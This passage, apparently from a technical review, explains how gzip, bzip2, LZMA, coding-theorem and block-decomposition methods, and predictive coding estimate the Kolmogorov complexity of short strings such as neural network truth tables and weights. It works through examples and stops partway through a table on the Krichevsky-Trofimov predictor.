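For functions of seven inputs, the risk that a simple truth table looks random seems small. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long output, whereas the network of Valle Pérez and colleagues maps 64,032 bits of weights to a truth table of 128 bits. With so many random bits going in, an irregular truth table can easily be as complex as it looks.

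With more inputs, the truth table can take more bits than the weights. A network with 20 inputs and the same two layers of 40 neurons has 2,521 weights and biases, or 80,672 bits, and a truth table of 1,048,576 bits. Any function it can compute has a complexity of at most about 81,000 bits plus the length of a short program for running the network, which together come to less than 8% of the table's length. If its outputs looked irregular, K_LZ would still be near a million bits. Such outputs are possible in principle. Mingard and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with tanh neurons, as the number of layers and the size of the weights grow without limit, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin tosses. A real network with large weights and many layers may come close to this limit while its weights take far fewer bits than its truth table. The table would then be pseudorandom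 in the sense that the condition excludes.

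## Estimates from file compressors such as gzip, bzip2 and LZMA

Unlike K_LZ, the size of a compressed file is the length of an actual code, so adding the length of the decompressor gives an upper bound on K. gzip, bzip2 and LZMA are also free and fast, so they are an obvious alternative to a phrase counter. However, they work on bytes rather than individual bits, and they need a fairly long file before they save anything, whereas a truth table for seven inputs fills only 16 bytes.

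### How the three compressors work

*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) describes the method behind gzip. gzip first applies LZ77 to whole bytes, replacing repeated stretches with pointers to earlier copies. Each pointer gives the length of the stretch, from 3 to 258 bytes, and the distance back to the earlier copy, up to 32,768 bytes. The remaining bytes are kept as literals. gzip then encodes the literals, lengths and distances with Huffman coding, which gives more common symbols shorter codes. The code table is either part of the format or fitted to the data and stored in the file.

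gzip therefore exploits exact repeats of three or more whole bytes within 32 KB, and it gains when some bytes are more common than others. It cannot use the fact that one byte makes another more likely, as q does with u in English, unless the two belong to a longer repeat.

bzip2 combines Huffman coding with block sorting, according to the manual by Seward (2019), *bzip2 and libbzip2, version 1.0.8*. Block sorting, also known as the Burrows-Wheeler transform, rearranges a text so that equal symbols tend to end up side by side. Cebrián Ramos (2007), in *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, works through the string drdobbsdrdobbs:

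1. Write down all 14 rotations of the string, each of which moves some of the first letters to the end.
2. Sort the rotations alphabetically and keep the last letter of each. This gives oobbrrssddddbb.
3. Replace each letter by its position in a list of the letters, counting from 0, and then move that letter to the front of the list. This gives 20103040400030.
4. Write the numbers in a Huffman code, where 0 gets a short code because it is so common.

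The last letter of a rotation comes just before its first letter in the original string, so sorting the rotations groups together letters that precede similar text. In English, many rotations that begin with "he " end in t. bzip2 can use such tendencies even without long exact repeats. It compresses blocks of 100,000 to 900,000 bytes separately, so it can't use similarities between blocks.

LZMA finds repeats much as gzip does, but over a longer window. *lzma file format* describes a header with four bytes for the window size, enough for about 4 GB. LZMA also replaces Huffman coding with range coding, which can spend a fraction of a bit on a symbol. It encodes its output as yes-or-no decisions and keeps a running estimate of each answer's probability in each context. For a literal, the context can include up to eight bits of the previous byte and the literal's position modulo 2, 4, 8 or 16.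 LZMA can therefore exploit dependence between neighbouring bytes and data arranged in fixed-width columns.

LZMA's probability estimates start at one half and move 1/32 of the way towards each answer, so they adapt slowly. If the answer in some context is always no, LZMA uses roughly 25 bits before further answers take almost none. That is negligible for a large file, but it is a fifth of the length of a 128-bit truth table.

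### Sixteen bytes of truth table

gzip's fixed overhead is larger than the truth table itself. According to Deutsch (1996), in *GZIP file format specification version 4.3*, a file starts with a ten-byte header, which includes two identification bytes and a time stamp. It ends with a four-byte checksum and a four-byte record of the original length. That makes 18 bytes before any data, while the table has 16. The header can also hold the name of the original file, so saving a table as parity.txt can add another 11 bytes to its "complexity".

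bzip2 has no official format specification, as Skia's *Bzip2* points out, but Forensics Wiki's *Bzip2* lists the fields. The file has a four-byte header, and each block adds a 48-bit marker, a 32-bit checksum, one flag bit and a 24-bit pointer needed to undo the sorting. These add up to 137 bits, more than the 128 bits of the table. Seward puts the total overhead at about 50 bytes. The LZMA header takes 13 bytes.

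Fixed overhead is easy to subtract, and for gzip the rest can be worked out by hand from the code table in the format. A string of 128 zeros packs into 16 zero bytes. gzip can write this as one literal zero (8 bits) and a copy of length 15 from distance 1 (13 bits), with 3 bits to open the block and 7 to close it. The total is 31 bits, which rounds up to four bytes. The same calculation for other functions of seven inputs gives:

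| Function | Packed bytes | Bits | Bytes without overhead | gzip file in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 16 × 00000000 | 31 | 4 | 22 |
| Copy of input 7 | 16 × 01010101 | 31 | 4 | 22 |
| AND of all inputs | 15 × 00000000, then 00000001 | 39 | 5 | 23 |
| Copy of input 1 | 8 × 00000000, 8 × 11111111 | 51 | 7 | 25 |
| Copy of input 2 | alternating runs of 4 | 64 | 8 | 26 |
| Parity | 01101001 and 10010110, mixed | 100 | 13 | 31 |
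| Coin tosses, no repeated stretch | 16 irregular bytes | about 145 | about 19 | about 37 |

The ranking is sensible, with the constant function first and coin tosses last, but the scale is very coarse. Without the overhead, sizes run from 4 to 20 bytes, so there are at most 17 different scores for 2^128 functions. A constant function ties with a copy of the last input. A copied input compresses to between four and eight bytes depending on the input, so the effect of input order is as strong here as it was for K_LZ.

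Some of the remaining variation is unrelated to structure. The built-in code table uses nine bits for a byte whose first four bits are 1001 or higher, and eight bits for any other byte. An irregular table made up entirely of bytes that take nine bits is encoded in 20 bytes, but flipping all its outputs reduces this to 18.

### Packed bits and characters

Researchers can avoid packing by storing each output as a character, "0" or "1". The table then takes 128 bytes instead of 16, and gzip can find a repeat that starts at any bit. The drawback is that the file becomes compressible for reasons unrelated to the function. For example, if a file stores a million random coin tosses as characters, gzip can shrink it even without finding any repeats. Its Huffman code can use one bit for one character and two bits for the other, with the remaining two-bit code marking the end of the data. This averages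 1.5 bits per toss, so the file shrinks from 1,000,000 bytes to about 190,000, a reduction of more than 80%. The right comparison is with the 125,000 bytes that the tosses take when packed.

Packing bits into bytes hides patterns that don't line up with the bytes. Suppose a network's thresholded outputs on a grid of 101 × 101 points form identical rows. Each row takes 101 bits, or 12 bytes and 5 bits, so the second row starts in the middle of a byte and its packed bytes differ from those of the first row. The same bytes recur only after eight rows. A phrase counter that reads individual bits finds the repeat after one row, and gzip would too if each row started on a new byte. Truth tables in numerical order are less affected because their repeats usually lie at distances that are powers of two.

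Layout can also affect the estimate when outputs have more than two levels. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) considers this for network weights rounded to a few bits. One can write all the bits of each weight in turn, or the first bit of every weight, then the second bit of every weight, and so on. K is the same for both layouts up to a constant, but an estimator that works on small blocks can give different results, because the layout determines which patterns fit inside a block. The paper's estimator is based on small Turing machines, but the same applies to gzip, which matches whole bytes.

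### How long the string has to be

Seward writes that bzip2 tends to enlarge files of less than about 100 bytes. A function's truth table takes up 64 bytes for nine inputs and 128 bytes for ten, so bzip2 starts to save space at around ten inputs. Cebrián Ramos gives 1 KB, the size of a truth table for 13 inputs, as the lower end of the range in which gzip and bzip2 are suitable for comparing files.

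Gzip's 18 bytes of overhead are less than 2% of an incompressible 1 KB truth table, but they matter far more for simple functions, which are the focus of studies of simplicity bias. The constant function of 13 inputs needs ten bytes of data by the method used for the table above, so the overhead is almost two thirds of the file. It is therefore still necessary to subtract the overhead at lengths well beyond the point where gzip becomes useful.

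Long strings have the opposite problem, because a compressor can only find repeats within a limited distance. Consider a function of 20 inputs that ignores its first input and is otherwise irregular. Its table fills 128 KB, and the second half is an exact copy of the first, so K is about 64 KB. The copy lies 64 KB back, twice the length of gzip's window, so the gzip file is about as large as the table. If the function ignores its last input instead, every output appears twice in a row. Only 16 of the 256 possible bytes then occur, and gzip's Huffman code stores each one in about four bits, which gives a file of about 64 KB. The two functions are equally simple and differ only in the names of the inputs, but gzip's estimate for the first is about twice its estimate for the second. bzip2 with its largest block, or LZMA with a window longer than the table, can find the repeat in both cases.

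The choice of compressor matters even when every compressor works properly. Cebrián Ramos compared several compressors on the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of 18 files, mostly English text and program code. One was PPMZ, which predicts each byte from the bytes before it.

| Compressor and setting | Compressed size relative to original | Suitable total length, in KB |
|---|---|---|
| PPMZ | 25% | no limit |
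| bzip2, best compression | 27% | 1 to 900 |
| bzip2, fastest | 29% | 1 to 100 |
| gzip, best compression | 32% | 1 to 64 |
| gzip, fastest | 38% | 1 to 64 |

The largest estimate is about one and a half times the smallest. Each one is an upper bound on K once we add the decompressor's length, so the smallest is the tightest. A researcher can therefore run several compressors and keep the shortest result, adding a few bits to record which one produced it. To compare many strings, however, the researcher needs to use the same set of compressors and settings for each.

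### Differences in compressed size

Let C(x) be the compressed size of a string x. The difference C(x) − C(y) cancels the fixed header and the length of the decompressor. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses such a difference to define a good regulator, for example a device that keeps a signal steady. It subtracts the complexity of the system's output with the regulator on from the complexity with it off. The theory uses Kolmogorov complexity K, and the paper suggests fixed code lengths as the practical substitute. The same approach could compare a network's outputs before and after training.

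Subtraction does not remove the Huffman table that gzip fits to the data, because the table's length depends on the string. Also, C(x) and C(y) are upper bounds on K(x) and K(y), but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on K(x) − K(y). For example, if x is the output of a pseudorandom generator and y is a series of tosses of a slightly biased coin, C(x) can be larger than C(y) even though K(x) is far smaller than K(y).

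Another way to reduce the overhead per string is to compress many short strings in one file. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and colleagues did this in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and an Empirical Validation of the Coding Theorem Method* (2012) to check their own complexity estimates for very short strings. They joined strings that their method rated equally complex and left out duplicates because a compressor could easily exploit them.

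Duplicates would be a serious problem for truth tables. Joining the tables from 10,000 random settings of a network's weights gives a file of 160,000 bytes, a good length for bzip2. But a network with a strong simplicity bias produces the constant functions repeatedly, and the compressor stores each repeat in few bytes, so the compressed size depends on how often functions recur as well as on how complex they are. Removing duplicates solves this, but the result is still an average over a group of functions, and a plot of probability against complexity needs a score for each function.

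### The normalised compression distance

Cilibrasi and Vitányi proposed the normalised compression distance (NCD) in 2005 to measure how similar two strings are. It is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where xy is x followed by y. If x and y have much in common, the compressor can store y cheaply once it has x, so C(xy) is hardly larger than C(x) and the distance is near 0. If they have nothing in common, C(xy) is about C(x) + C(y) and the distance is near 1. The formula approximates an ideal distance that uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, max(K(x|y), K(y|x)) / max(K(x), K(y)).

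For network outputs, the normalized compression distance (NCD) could show whether two networks compute similar functions. It does not work for truth tables of seven inputs, because the compressor's fixed overhead cancels in the numerator but not in the denominator. For example, two unrelated irregular tables that each compress to 37 bytes with gzip take about 53 bytes when compressed together. Their distance is (53 − 37) / 37 ≈ 0.43, although it should be close to 1 for unrelated tables.

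The normalized compression distance between a string and itself should be 0. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, found that common compressors fail this test when the strings don't fit in the window or block. In his 2007 thesis, Cebrián Ramos computed this distance for the first n bytes of files from the Calgary Corpus, for increasing n. With gzip, the distance stayed between 0 and 0.1 up to 32 KB, then jumped to about 0.9. With bzip2 at its largest block size, it was between 0.2 and 0.3 up to 450 KB and rose steadily beyond that.

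The jump occurs because the second copy of a string starts n bytes after the first. Once n exceeds 32 KB, every byte of the first copy has left gzip's window before gzip reaches the matching byte in the second. bzip2 has to sort both copies in one block to pair up their letters, and two copies of more than 450 KB each don't fit in a 900 KB block. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* compares records from different decades and reports a gzip distance of 0.97 between the text for 1781–1790, about 39,000 words long, and itself. An irregular truth table of 19 inputs takes 64 KB and would fail in the same way, so gzip would treat two networks that compute the same function as almost unrelated.

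Borbely (2015) notes that most successful uses of the NCD have involved fairly small files. For example, studies of music used MIDI files, which list the notes, rather than the much larger MP3 recordings.

Distances can also exceed 1, and possible causes include noise in one of the files as well as a faulty compressor. Cebrián Ramos replaced a growing share of the bytes in one of two files with random ones. For texts, DNA sequences and songs, the distance rose to a peak before all the bytes were random and then fell slightly. The peak could be above 1 but was usually below 1.1. Groupings of texts by author changed little even with a lot of noise, which suggests that the NCD is more reliable for ranking similarities than for measuring them.

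### Labels, grids and generated text

Many network outputs are longer than a seven-input truth table. The 64 × 64 grids that Teney and colleagues used take up 4 KB at one byte per value, which is long enough for gzip and bzip2. The compressed size still depends on how the values are rounded and the order in which the grid is read.

Image labels can be long enough too, but their compressed size reveals little about the classifier. Ten thousand labels from ten equally common classes, at one byte each, take up 10,000 bytes. gzip's Huffman code needs about 3.5 bits per label, so the file shrinks to about 4,400 bytes even if the labels are random. A perfect classifier's labels shrink by about the same amount if the images are in random order. In principle, one could estimate K(labels | inputs) by compressing the images followed by the labels and subtracting the compressed size of the images alone.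 But gzip, bzip2 and LZMA rely on repeated bytes and local statistics, so they can't use a photograph's pixels to predict its label. The difference would be close to the size of the labels compressed on their own.

Comparing the labels that two networks give the same images is more promising, because the images can stay in any fixed order. Suppose the networks disagree on 500 of 10,000 images, spread at random. Given the first list of labels, it takes about 560 bytes to specify which 500 labels differ in the second list and what they are. gzip can copy the stretches where the lists agree, but it has to encode the distance of 10,000 bytes again for each copy, which takes at least 12 bits. With about 500 copies, the distances alone take about 750 bytes. LZMA keeps a short list of recent distances and can reuse them in fewer bits, so it should come closer to 560 bytes.

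Generated text suits file compressors best, since it has a natural order and can be as long as the researcher likes. Deutsch reports that English usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which is about 2.7 to 3.2 bits per character. Text that repeats in a loop compresses far more, because gzip can copy up to 258 bytes at a time. If a researcher saves two-byte token numbers instead of characters, gzip uses one code table for both bytes, although the two bytes have different statistics. LZMA can keep separate estimates for odd and even byte positions.

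These compressors also miss the most structure in ordinary text. They detect repeated phrases and common letter combinations, but they don't use grammar or meaning to predict the next word. Learned compressors, covered under code lengths from sequential prediction and language models, can use both.

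## Estimates from small Turing machines

File compressors need a string of about a hundred bytes before they save any space. The coding theorem method (CTM) is meant for much shorter strings, up to about 12 bits. It relies on Levin's theorem that a string has a short program exactly when random programs print it often. Instead of random programs, CTM runs all Turing machines of a certain small size and counts how often they output each string. The block decomposition method (BDM) then combines these counts into estimates for longer strings.

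### Counting what small machines print

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number n of internal states. In each state it has one instruction to follow when it reads a 0 and another when it reads a 1, so it has 2n instructions. An instruction can write a 0 or a 1, move the head left or right, and switch to any of the n states, which gives 4n possibilities. It can also write a 0 or a 1 and halt, which gives two more. There are therefore (4n + 2)^(2n) machines with n states, which is 10,000 for two states and about 26.6 trillion for five.

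The method has four steps:

1. Start every machine with n states on a blank tape, which has a 0 in every cell.
2. Run each machine until it halts or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Discard those that reach the limit.
3. For each machine that halts, record the string in the cells that its head has visited.
4. Let D(s) be the share of halting machines that produced the string s. The estimate is CTM(s) = −log2 D(s).

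Suppose a five-state machine writes a 1, moves right and switches to its second state, where it writes another 1 and halts with the output 11. It uses only two of its ten instructions, and the other eight could be anything. So 22^8 machines, or one in 484, behave in exactly this way. A string that takes more instructions to produce comes from fewer machines and gets a higher complexity estimate.

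For machines with two, three and four states, the step limit is exact, because mathematicians know that the longest run of any machine that halts is 6, 21 and 107 steps respectively. For five states, Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) report a limit of 500 steps in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*. This limit discards some machines that do halt, such as one that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found around 1990, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. These machines are probably too rare to affect the estimates for common strings much.

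The first instruction determines what a machine will do if it makes the machine halt at once, or stay in its first state and run along the blank tape forever. Machines that start by moving left are mirror images of machines that start by moving right. Excluding the left-moving machines and those whose behavior is already known reduces the options for the first instruction from 22 to eight, so the computer had to run only 9,658,153,742,336 machines, which took 450 days. Six states would mean about 3,800 times as many machines.

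The five-state machines produce every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits. Zenil and colleagues give the missing pair a value slightly above the highest in the table. (Their text credits the 12-bit strings to two-state machines. This must be a slip, since 2,000 machines cannot print 4,094 different strings.)

### What the tables contain

In his 2020 review, Zenil prints the results for all three-state machines, each run once on a tape of zeros and once on a tape of ones. The four-bit strings in this table are also the truth tables of the functions of two inputs:

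| String | Function | Share of halting runs | CTM estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Always 0 | 0.0968% | 10.0 |
| 0010 | Input 1 and not input 2 | 0.0699% | 10.5 |
| 0101 | Copy input 2 | 0.0651% | 10.6 |
| 0001 | AND | 0.0527% | 10.9 |
| 0110 | XOR | 0.0510% | 10.9 |
| 0011 | Copy input 1 | 0.0321% | 11.6 |

The estimates are much larger than the strings' four-bit length because only about 1% of halting runs leave a four-bit string. This adds 6.7 bits to every estimate in the table, and subtracting it leaves values from 3.3 to 4.9 bits. The constant function has the lowest estimate, as it should, but copying the first input has the highest, above XOR. Copying the second input is equally simple, yet its estimate is a full bit lower, so CTM depends on input order too.

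The estimates for longer strings come from very few machines. In the three-state table, the frequency of every six-bit string is a small multiple, from one to eight, of the table's lowest frequency. The table includes 0101010 but not the shorter 010101.

The five-state table is much finer. It gives 26.99 bits to 010101010101, 29 to 101010010101 and 33.13 to 011010011001, which is the beginning of parity's truth table. Its highest value for a 12-bit string is 37.4. Zenil and colleagues use 101010010101 and 011010011001 as examples of strings that look irregular by entropy measures but that small machines print comparatively often.

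Because the shares D(s) add up to 1, they define a code that uses about CTM(s) bits for each string. The decoder needs only a short program that reruns the machines. CTM(s) plus the length of that program is therefore an upper bound on K(s), but a poor one, since storing a 12-bit string directly takes only 12 bits. CTM is useful only for ranking strings of equal length.

### Blocks of a longer string

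A truth table for seven inputs has 128 bits, over ten times the length that the five-state table covers. BDM cuts such a string into blocks and looks up each distinct block in the table:

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(b) + log2 n(b)]

The sum runs over the distinct blocks b, and n(b) is the number of times b occurs. Repeats are cheap because each distinct block counts in full only once. A 24-bit string consists of two 12-bit blocks, so the values above are enough for a few examples:

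| First block | Second block | Calculation | BDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101010101 | 010101010101 | 26.99 + log2 2 | 27.99 |
| 010101010101 | 101010101010 | 26.99 + 26.99 | 53.98 |
| 010101010101 | 011010011001 | 26.99 + 33.13 | 60.12 |
| 011010011001 | 010101010101 | 33.13 + 26.99 | 60.12 |

The string with 53.98 bits is almost as simple as the one with 27.99, since its second block is the first with every bit flipped. BDM adds the full estimate for each block because the two are not identical. Swapping the two blocks in the last rows does not change the result, because BDM does not depend on their order.

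BDM ignores the order of the blocks, so it is not the length of a code. Shuffling the blocks of parity's truth table, for example, doesn't change its BDM. A 128-bit truth table has 16 blocks of eight bits. If they all differ, they can be arranged in 16! ways, and specifying the right one takes about 44 bits that BDM leaves out. The upper bound that Zenil and colleagues prove for K adds a correction for the arrangement, but the correction grows with the square of the number of bits needed to specify it, so the bound is of no use for a 128-bit string.

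Overlapping blocks restore some information about the order. A window of 12 bits slides along the string one bit at a time, and BDM looks up every window. For the 24-bit alternating string there are 13 windows, seven that start with 0 and six that start with 1, and the total is

26.99 + log2 7 + 26.99 + log2 6 ≈ 59.4

That is more than twice the 27.99 bits without overlap. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping systematically overestimates complexity, more so for complex strings than for simple ones.

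Strings whose length is not a multiple of the block length have bits left over. With 12-bit blocks, a 128-bit truth table splits into ten blocks with eight bits left over. If a program drops the leftover bits, the AND of seven inputs gets the same score as the constant function, because its only 1 is the last bit. The program can instead look up the leftover bits as a shorter string, join the end of the string to its beginning so that overlapping windows cover everything, or pad the string with something simple and subtract the padding's estimated complexity. Eight-bit blocks avoid the problem because 128 is a multiple of eight.

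The block length also affects which functions look simple, and neither eight nor 12 bits is more correct. With eight-bit blocks, parity and the functions that copy one of the first four inputs each have two distinct blocks, and each block occurs eight times. Parity is therefore close to the bottom of this scale, whereas it is in the middle of the K_LZ scale. With 12-bit blocks, parity has four distinct blocks and the function that copies the last input has one.

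BDM has the opposite problem with long strings. It underestimates the complexity of most of them, because there are only 4,096 possible 12-bit blocks. A truth table for 20 inputs has 1,048,576 bits. If every block occurs about 21 times, each adds at most 37.4 bits, plus log2 21 ≈ 4.4 for its repeats, so BDM is at most about 171,000 bits. Nearly all strings of this length have a complexity of about a million bits. Doubling the length adds only another 4,096 bits to the maximum. Zenil and colleagues prove that BDM differs from the entropy of the blocks by at most a term that grows logarithmically with the number of blocks. But this entropy is the average per block, which is never more than 12 bits, so the theorem does not show that BDM is a good estimate for the whole string.

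Another version handles two-dimensional data, using Turing machines that move over a grid of cells. Its table covers all 65,536 blocks of 4 × 4 bits. This version suits thresholded network outputs on a grid because the cells don't have to be arranged in a sequence first, though the estimate still depends on where the block boundaries fall.

### Small machines as a stand-in for all programs

Levin's theorem covers programs of every length and gives shorter ones more weight, whereas CTM gives every five-state machine the same weight and leaves out all larger ones. Zenil tests whether the resulting frequencies behave like algorithmic probabilities by comparing them with program length. For each string, he takes the first and smallest machine that prints it and counts the instructions it uses. The average CTM value is 2.5 bits for strings whose machine uses one instruction, 11.5 for five and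 37.6 for ten.

This agreement is mostly a consequence of how the method counts machines. A five-state machine that uses r of its ten instructions has 22^(10−r) versions that differ only in the unused instructions. Each additional instruction used therefore divides the frequency by 22, which adds log2 22 ≈ 4.5 bits to the estimate. The observed increase averages 3.9 bits per instruction. We would expect this pattern even if small machines were a poor guide to programs in general.

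Two universal machines can rank short strings differently, so changing the machines gives better evidence. Zenil reports that Turing machines, cellular automata (rows of cells that update according to their neighbours) and tag systems (which rewrite the two ends of a string) rank strings of up to about 20 bits similarly. They agree most closely on the most frequent strings. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the field, took this as a sign that most reasonable choices of machine give consistent results.

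The result supports ranking simple strings by CTM, but gives less support for ranking irregular strings, which are rare outputs and make up most of the 12-bit blocks in a typical truth table. Zenil also finds similar rankings with models of computation that are too weak to be universal. This agreement makes the rankings more robust, but it also suggests that they reflect what simple mechanical processes tend to produce, which are only a small part of what K covers.

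### Vitányi's criticism and Zenil's reply

Paul Vitányi, co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, makes three main objections to the method in a short review, *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020).

The most serious concerns the additive constant in Levin's theorem. The proof uses a machine that decodes a complicated code, and the length of that machine's description goes into the constant. Vitányi puts this at much more than 100 bits, while the experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits. So the theorem allows an error many times larger than the quantity itself. He concludes that the approach is "only suggestive" and that nobody can prove it correct as it stands. (He also says the strings have at most five bits, but the five-state table reaches 12.)

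Vitányi also objects that the papers treat any universal machine as a suitable reference. Given a universal machine U, one can build another that accepts only programs written twice in a row and runs one copy as U would. This machine is also universal, but its programs are twice as long, so all complexities double. The difference in complexity between the two machines then has no fixed limit, and the invariance theorem fails. The theorem holds only for "optimal" machines, which can simulate any other machine using a fixed number of extra program bits.

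His third objection is to a formula in *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (2015), which he reads as giving the i-th machine in an infinite list a weight of 1/i. These weights add up to infinity, whereas algorithmic probabilities can add up to at most 1. He is right that such weights cannot be probabilities, but the five-state table doesn't use them. It divides by the number of halting machines, so its shares add up to 1.

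Zenil wrote his 2020 review partly as a rebuttal. He does not claim that the constant is small, and he says CTM and BDM do not prove, among other things, that the reference machine is optimal, that the invariance theorem applies, or that the rankings are robust. He says algorithmic probability motivated CTM, but the two were never meant to be identical. He argues that machines like the one that reads everything twice are artificial, and that the agreement between natural models suggests the choice of machine matters less in practice than the theory allows. He also accuses Vitányi of a double standard. Vitányi defends file compressors on the assumption that natural data contain no structures like the digits of π, but for Zenil such structures are the reason to use Kolmogorov complexity instead of entropy.

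Zenil concedes that Levin's theorem guarantees nothing at 12 bits, so there is little left to dispute in the mathematics. His complaint about compressors is partly fair, because researchers also ignore a constant when they use them. However, a compressed file can be decoded, whereas BDM doesn't retain enough information to rebuild the string. CTM is therefore an empirical ranking of short strings, which has to be judged by tests such as the comparison with file compressors in the section on testing estimators.

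### Sharing code between blocks

Exact repetition is the only connection between distant parts of a string that BDM takes into account. A block and its negation, or a block and its mirror image, add as much to the estimate as two unrelated blocks. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version called BDM 2.0 that removes this restriction.

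The new method first finds programs that print each distinct block. It then chooses some of these programs as representatives and charges for them in full. Every other block costs only what it takes to derive it from a representative, in whichever of two ways is cheaper:

- transform the representative's output into the block, for example by flipping every bit;
- transform the representative's program into a program for the block.

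The second way can detect connections that are hard to see in the strings. Sakabe and colleagues give the example of cellular automata rules 90 and 91, whose rule tables differ in a single bit but which can produce quite different patterns. Repeats still add log2 n(b) to the total, and BDM 2.0 is the smallest total over all choices of programs and representatives.

In the 24-bit example with a block and its negation, the estimate falls from 53.98 to 26.99 plus the complexity of "flip every bit". Parity's two eight-bit blocks are also negations of each other, so its estimate would fall in the same way. In general, BDM 2.0 exceeds the old BDM by at most an overhead, which comes from the mismatch between each block's estimated complexity and that of its program. BDM 2.0 is lower than the old BDM whenever reuse reduces the estimate by more than this overhead.

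Choosing the best representatives is hard. Sakabe and colleagues prove this with a problem about networks of points called weighted dominating set. Each point has a weight, and the task is to pick points with the smallest total weight so that every other point is connected to at least one of them. Computer scientists know this problem to be NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm solves all large cases quickly. To turn it into a BDM 2.0 problem:

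1. Replace each point with a program whose cost is the point's weight.
2. Let deriving one program from another cost nothing if the two points are connected.
3. Otherwise, let it cost more than all the weights together.

The optimal solution never uses a derivation with a high value, because describing every program in full would give a lower total. So every program is either a representative or connected to one, and the total is the combined weight of the representatives. A fast exact method for BDM 2.0 would therefore also solve the dominating set problem. The proof allows arbitrary values, and Sakabe and colleagues note that the values in real CTM tables might make the problem easier.

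The hardness matters little for truth tables of seven inputs, which have at most 16 distinct eight-bit blocks. Once each block has a program, a computer can try all 65,535 sets of representatives. For long strings, Sakabe and colleagues suggest a greedy method that repeatedly picks the program with the lowest cost per newly covered block. This method has a guarantee only for a simplified version of the problem.

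BDM 2.0 needs tables of conditional complexity, which would record how often small machines turn one given block into another, and these tables don't exist yet. Sakabe and colleagues describe how to build them, but only as a roadmap. If the conditional estimates were too low, BDM 2.0 would find connections between blocks that aren't there. The formula also leaves out the bits needed to state which representative each block derives from, and it still ignores the order of the blocks when they don't overlap. A block derived from a representative cannot serve as the source for another block, so the method misses chains of related blocks.

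### Network weights during training

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues apply BDM to the weights of neural networks. They round each weight to an integer with a fixed number of bits, usually eight, and split the weight matrix into bit-planes, one for each bit position. They cut each plane into 4 × 4 blocks, compute the plane's BDM from the two-dimensional table, and add up the values for all planes. They divide this total by the score of a random object of the same size, so a result near 1 means the weights look random.

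In the main experiment, fully connected networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights learned to classify pictures of clothing. With more training images, test accuracy rose and the complexity of the weights fell. Neither gzip nor a version of BDM that keeps only the sign of each weight showed a comparable trend. The size of the fall is unclear. According to the text, the largest network ended at about 5% of its initial complexity, but a table in the paper gives a ratio of about 95% for a trained network, so the text may mean a 5% reduction.

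The estimate also rose when a network began to overfit, fitting its training data at the expense of new data. In another experiment, a small network learning arithmetic modulo 97 fitted its training examples within a few epochs (passes through the data) but generalised only after about 1,000. The complexity of its weights stayed high until then and kept falling afterwards. In 100 pretrained networks, the most significant bit-planes had the lowest complexity relative to random ones, while the least significant planes looked random.

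The 4 × 4 table limits how much of this the method can detect in large networks. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues calculate that 95% of the table's 65,536 entries will have appeared after about 196,000 random blocks, or 3.1 million weights per plane. Beyond that, almost all change in the estimate comes from the repeat counts. Adding up the planes also assumes they are independent, so any patterns they share make the total too high.

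These estimates describe the weights, not the function the network has learned. Swapping two hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, but it puts different bits together in the 4 × 4 blocks, so the estimate can change.

Simple weights guarantee a simple function, but the bound is far too loose to be useful here. The largest network's weights take up about 110 million bits at eight bits each. Even 5% of that is 5.5 million bits, whereas labels for 10,000 test images in ten classes never need more than about 33,000. The experiment with arithmetic modulo 97 could have provided a direct comparison, because it has at most 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible inputs. That is few enough to write out the network's answer to each one and estimate the complexity of that string as training proceeds.

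## Code lengths from sequential prediction and language models

BDM ignores the order of its blocks and K_LZ only counts phrases, so neither is the length of a code. A program that predicts a string one item at a time always gives one. If it assigns a probability to each possible next item given the items so far, a lossless code can store the string x in about

L(x) = −log2 p(x1) − log2 p(x2 | x1) − … − log2 p(xn | x1 … xn−1)

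bits. An item that the program expected with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and an item that it expected with probability 1/8 costs three. The predictor can be a simple counting rule, a neural network that learns as it goes, or a language model that has already read much of the internet.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding is the usual method for turning predictions into bits. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first items in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first item, divides that part among the possible second items in the same way, and continues to the end of the sequence. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities predicted for the actual items. The encoder then outputs enough binary digits to specify a number inside that interval.

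A narrow interval takes more digits to specify than a wide one. With exact arithmetic, the code is less than two bits longer than L(x) (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023, *Language Modeling Is Compression*). This overhead occurs once per string, and rounding on a real computer adds a negligible amount. The decoder can divide the interval in the same way because it runs the same predictor on the items it has already recovered. As with any lossless code, L(x) plus the length of the predictor's program is an upper bound on K(x), up to a constant.

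### The Krichevsky-Trofimov predictor on eight bits

Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed a predictor that uses only the counts of earlier zeros and ones. After a zeros and b ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1) of being 1. This probability starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed share of ones. A variant keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. The table lists the probability that each predictor gave to the bit that occurred, with the code length in bits in brackets.

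| Position | 00000000, no context | 01010101, no context | 01010101, one bit back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (1.00) | 1/2 (1.00) | 1/2 (1.00) |
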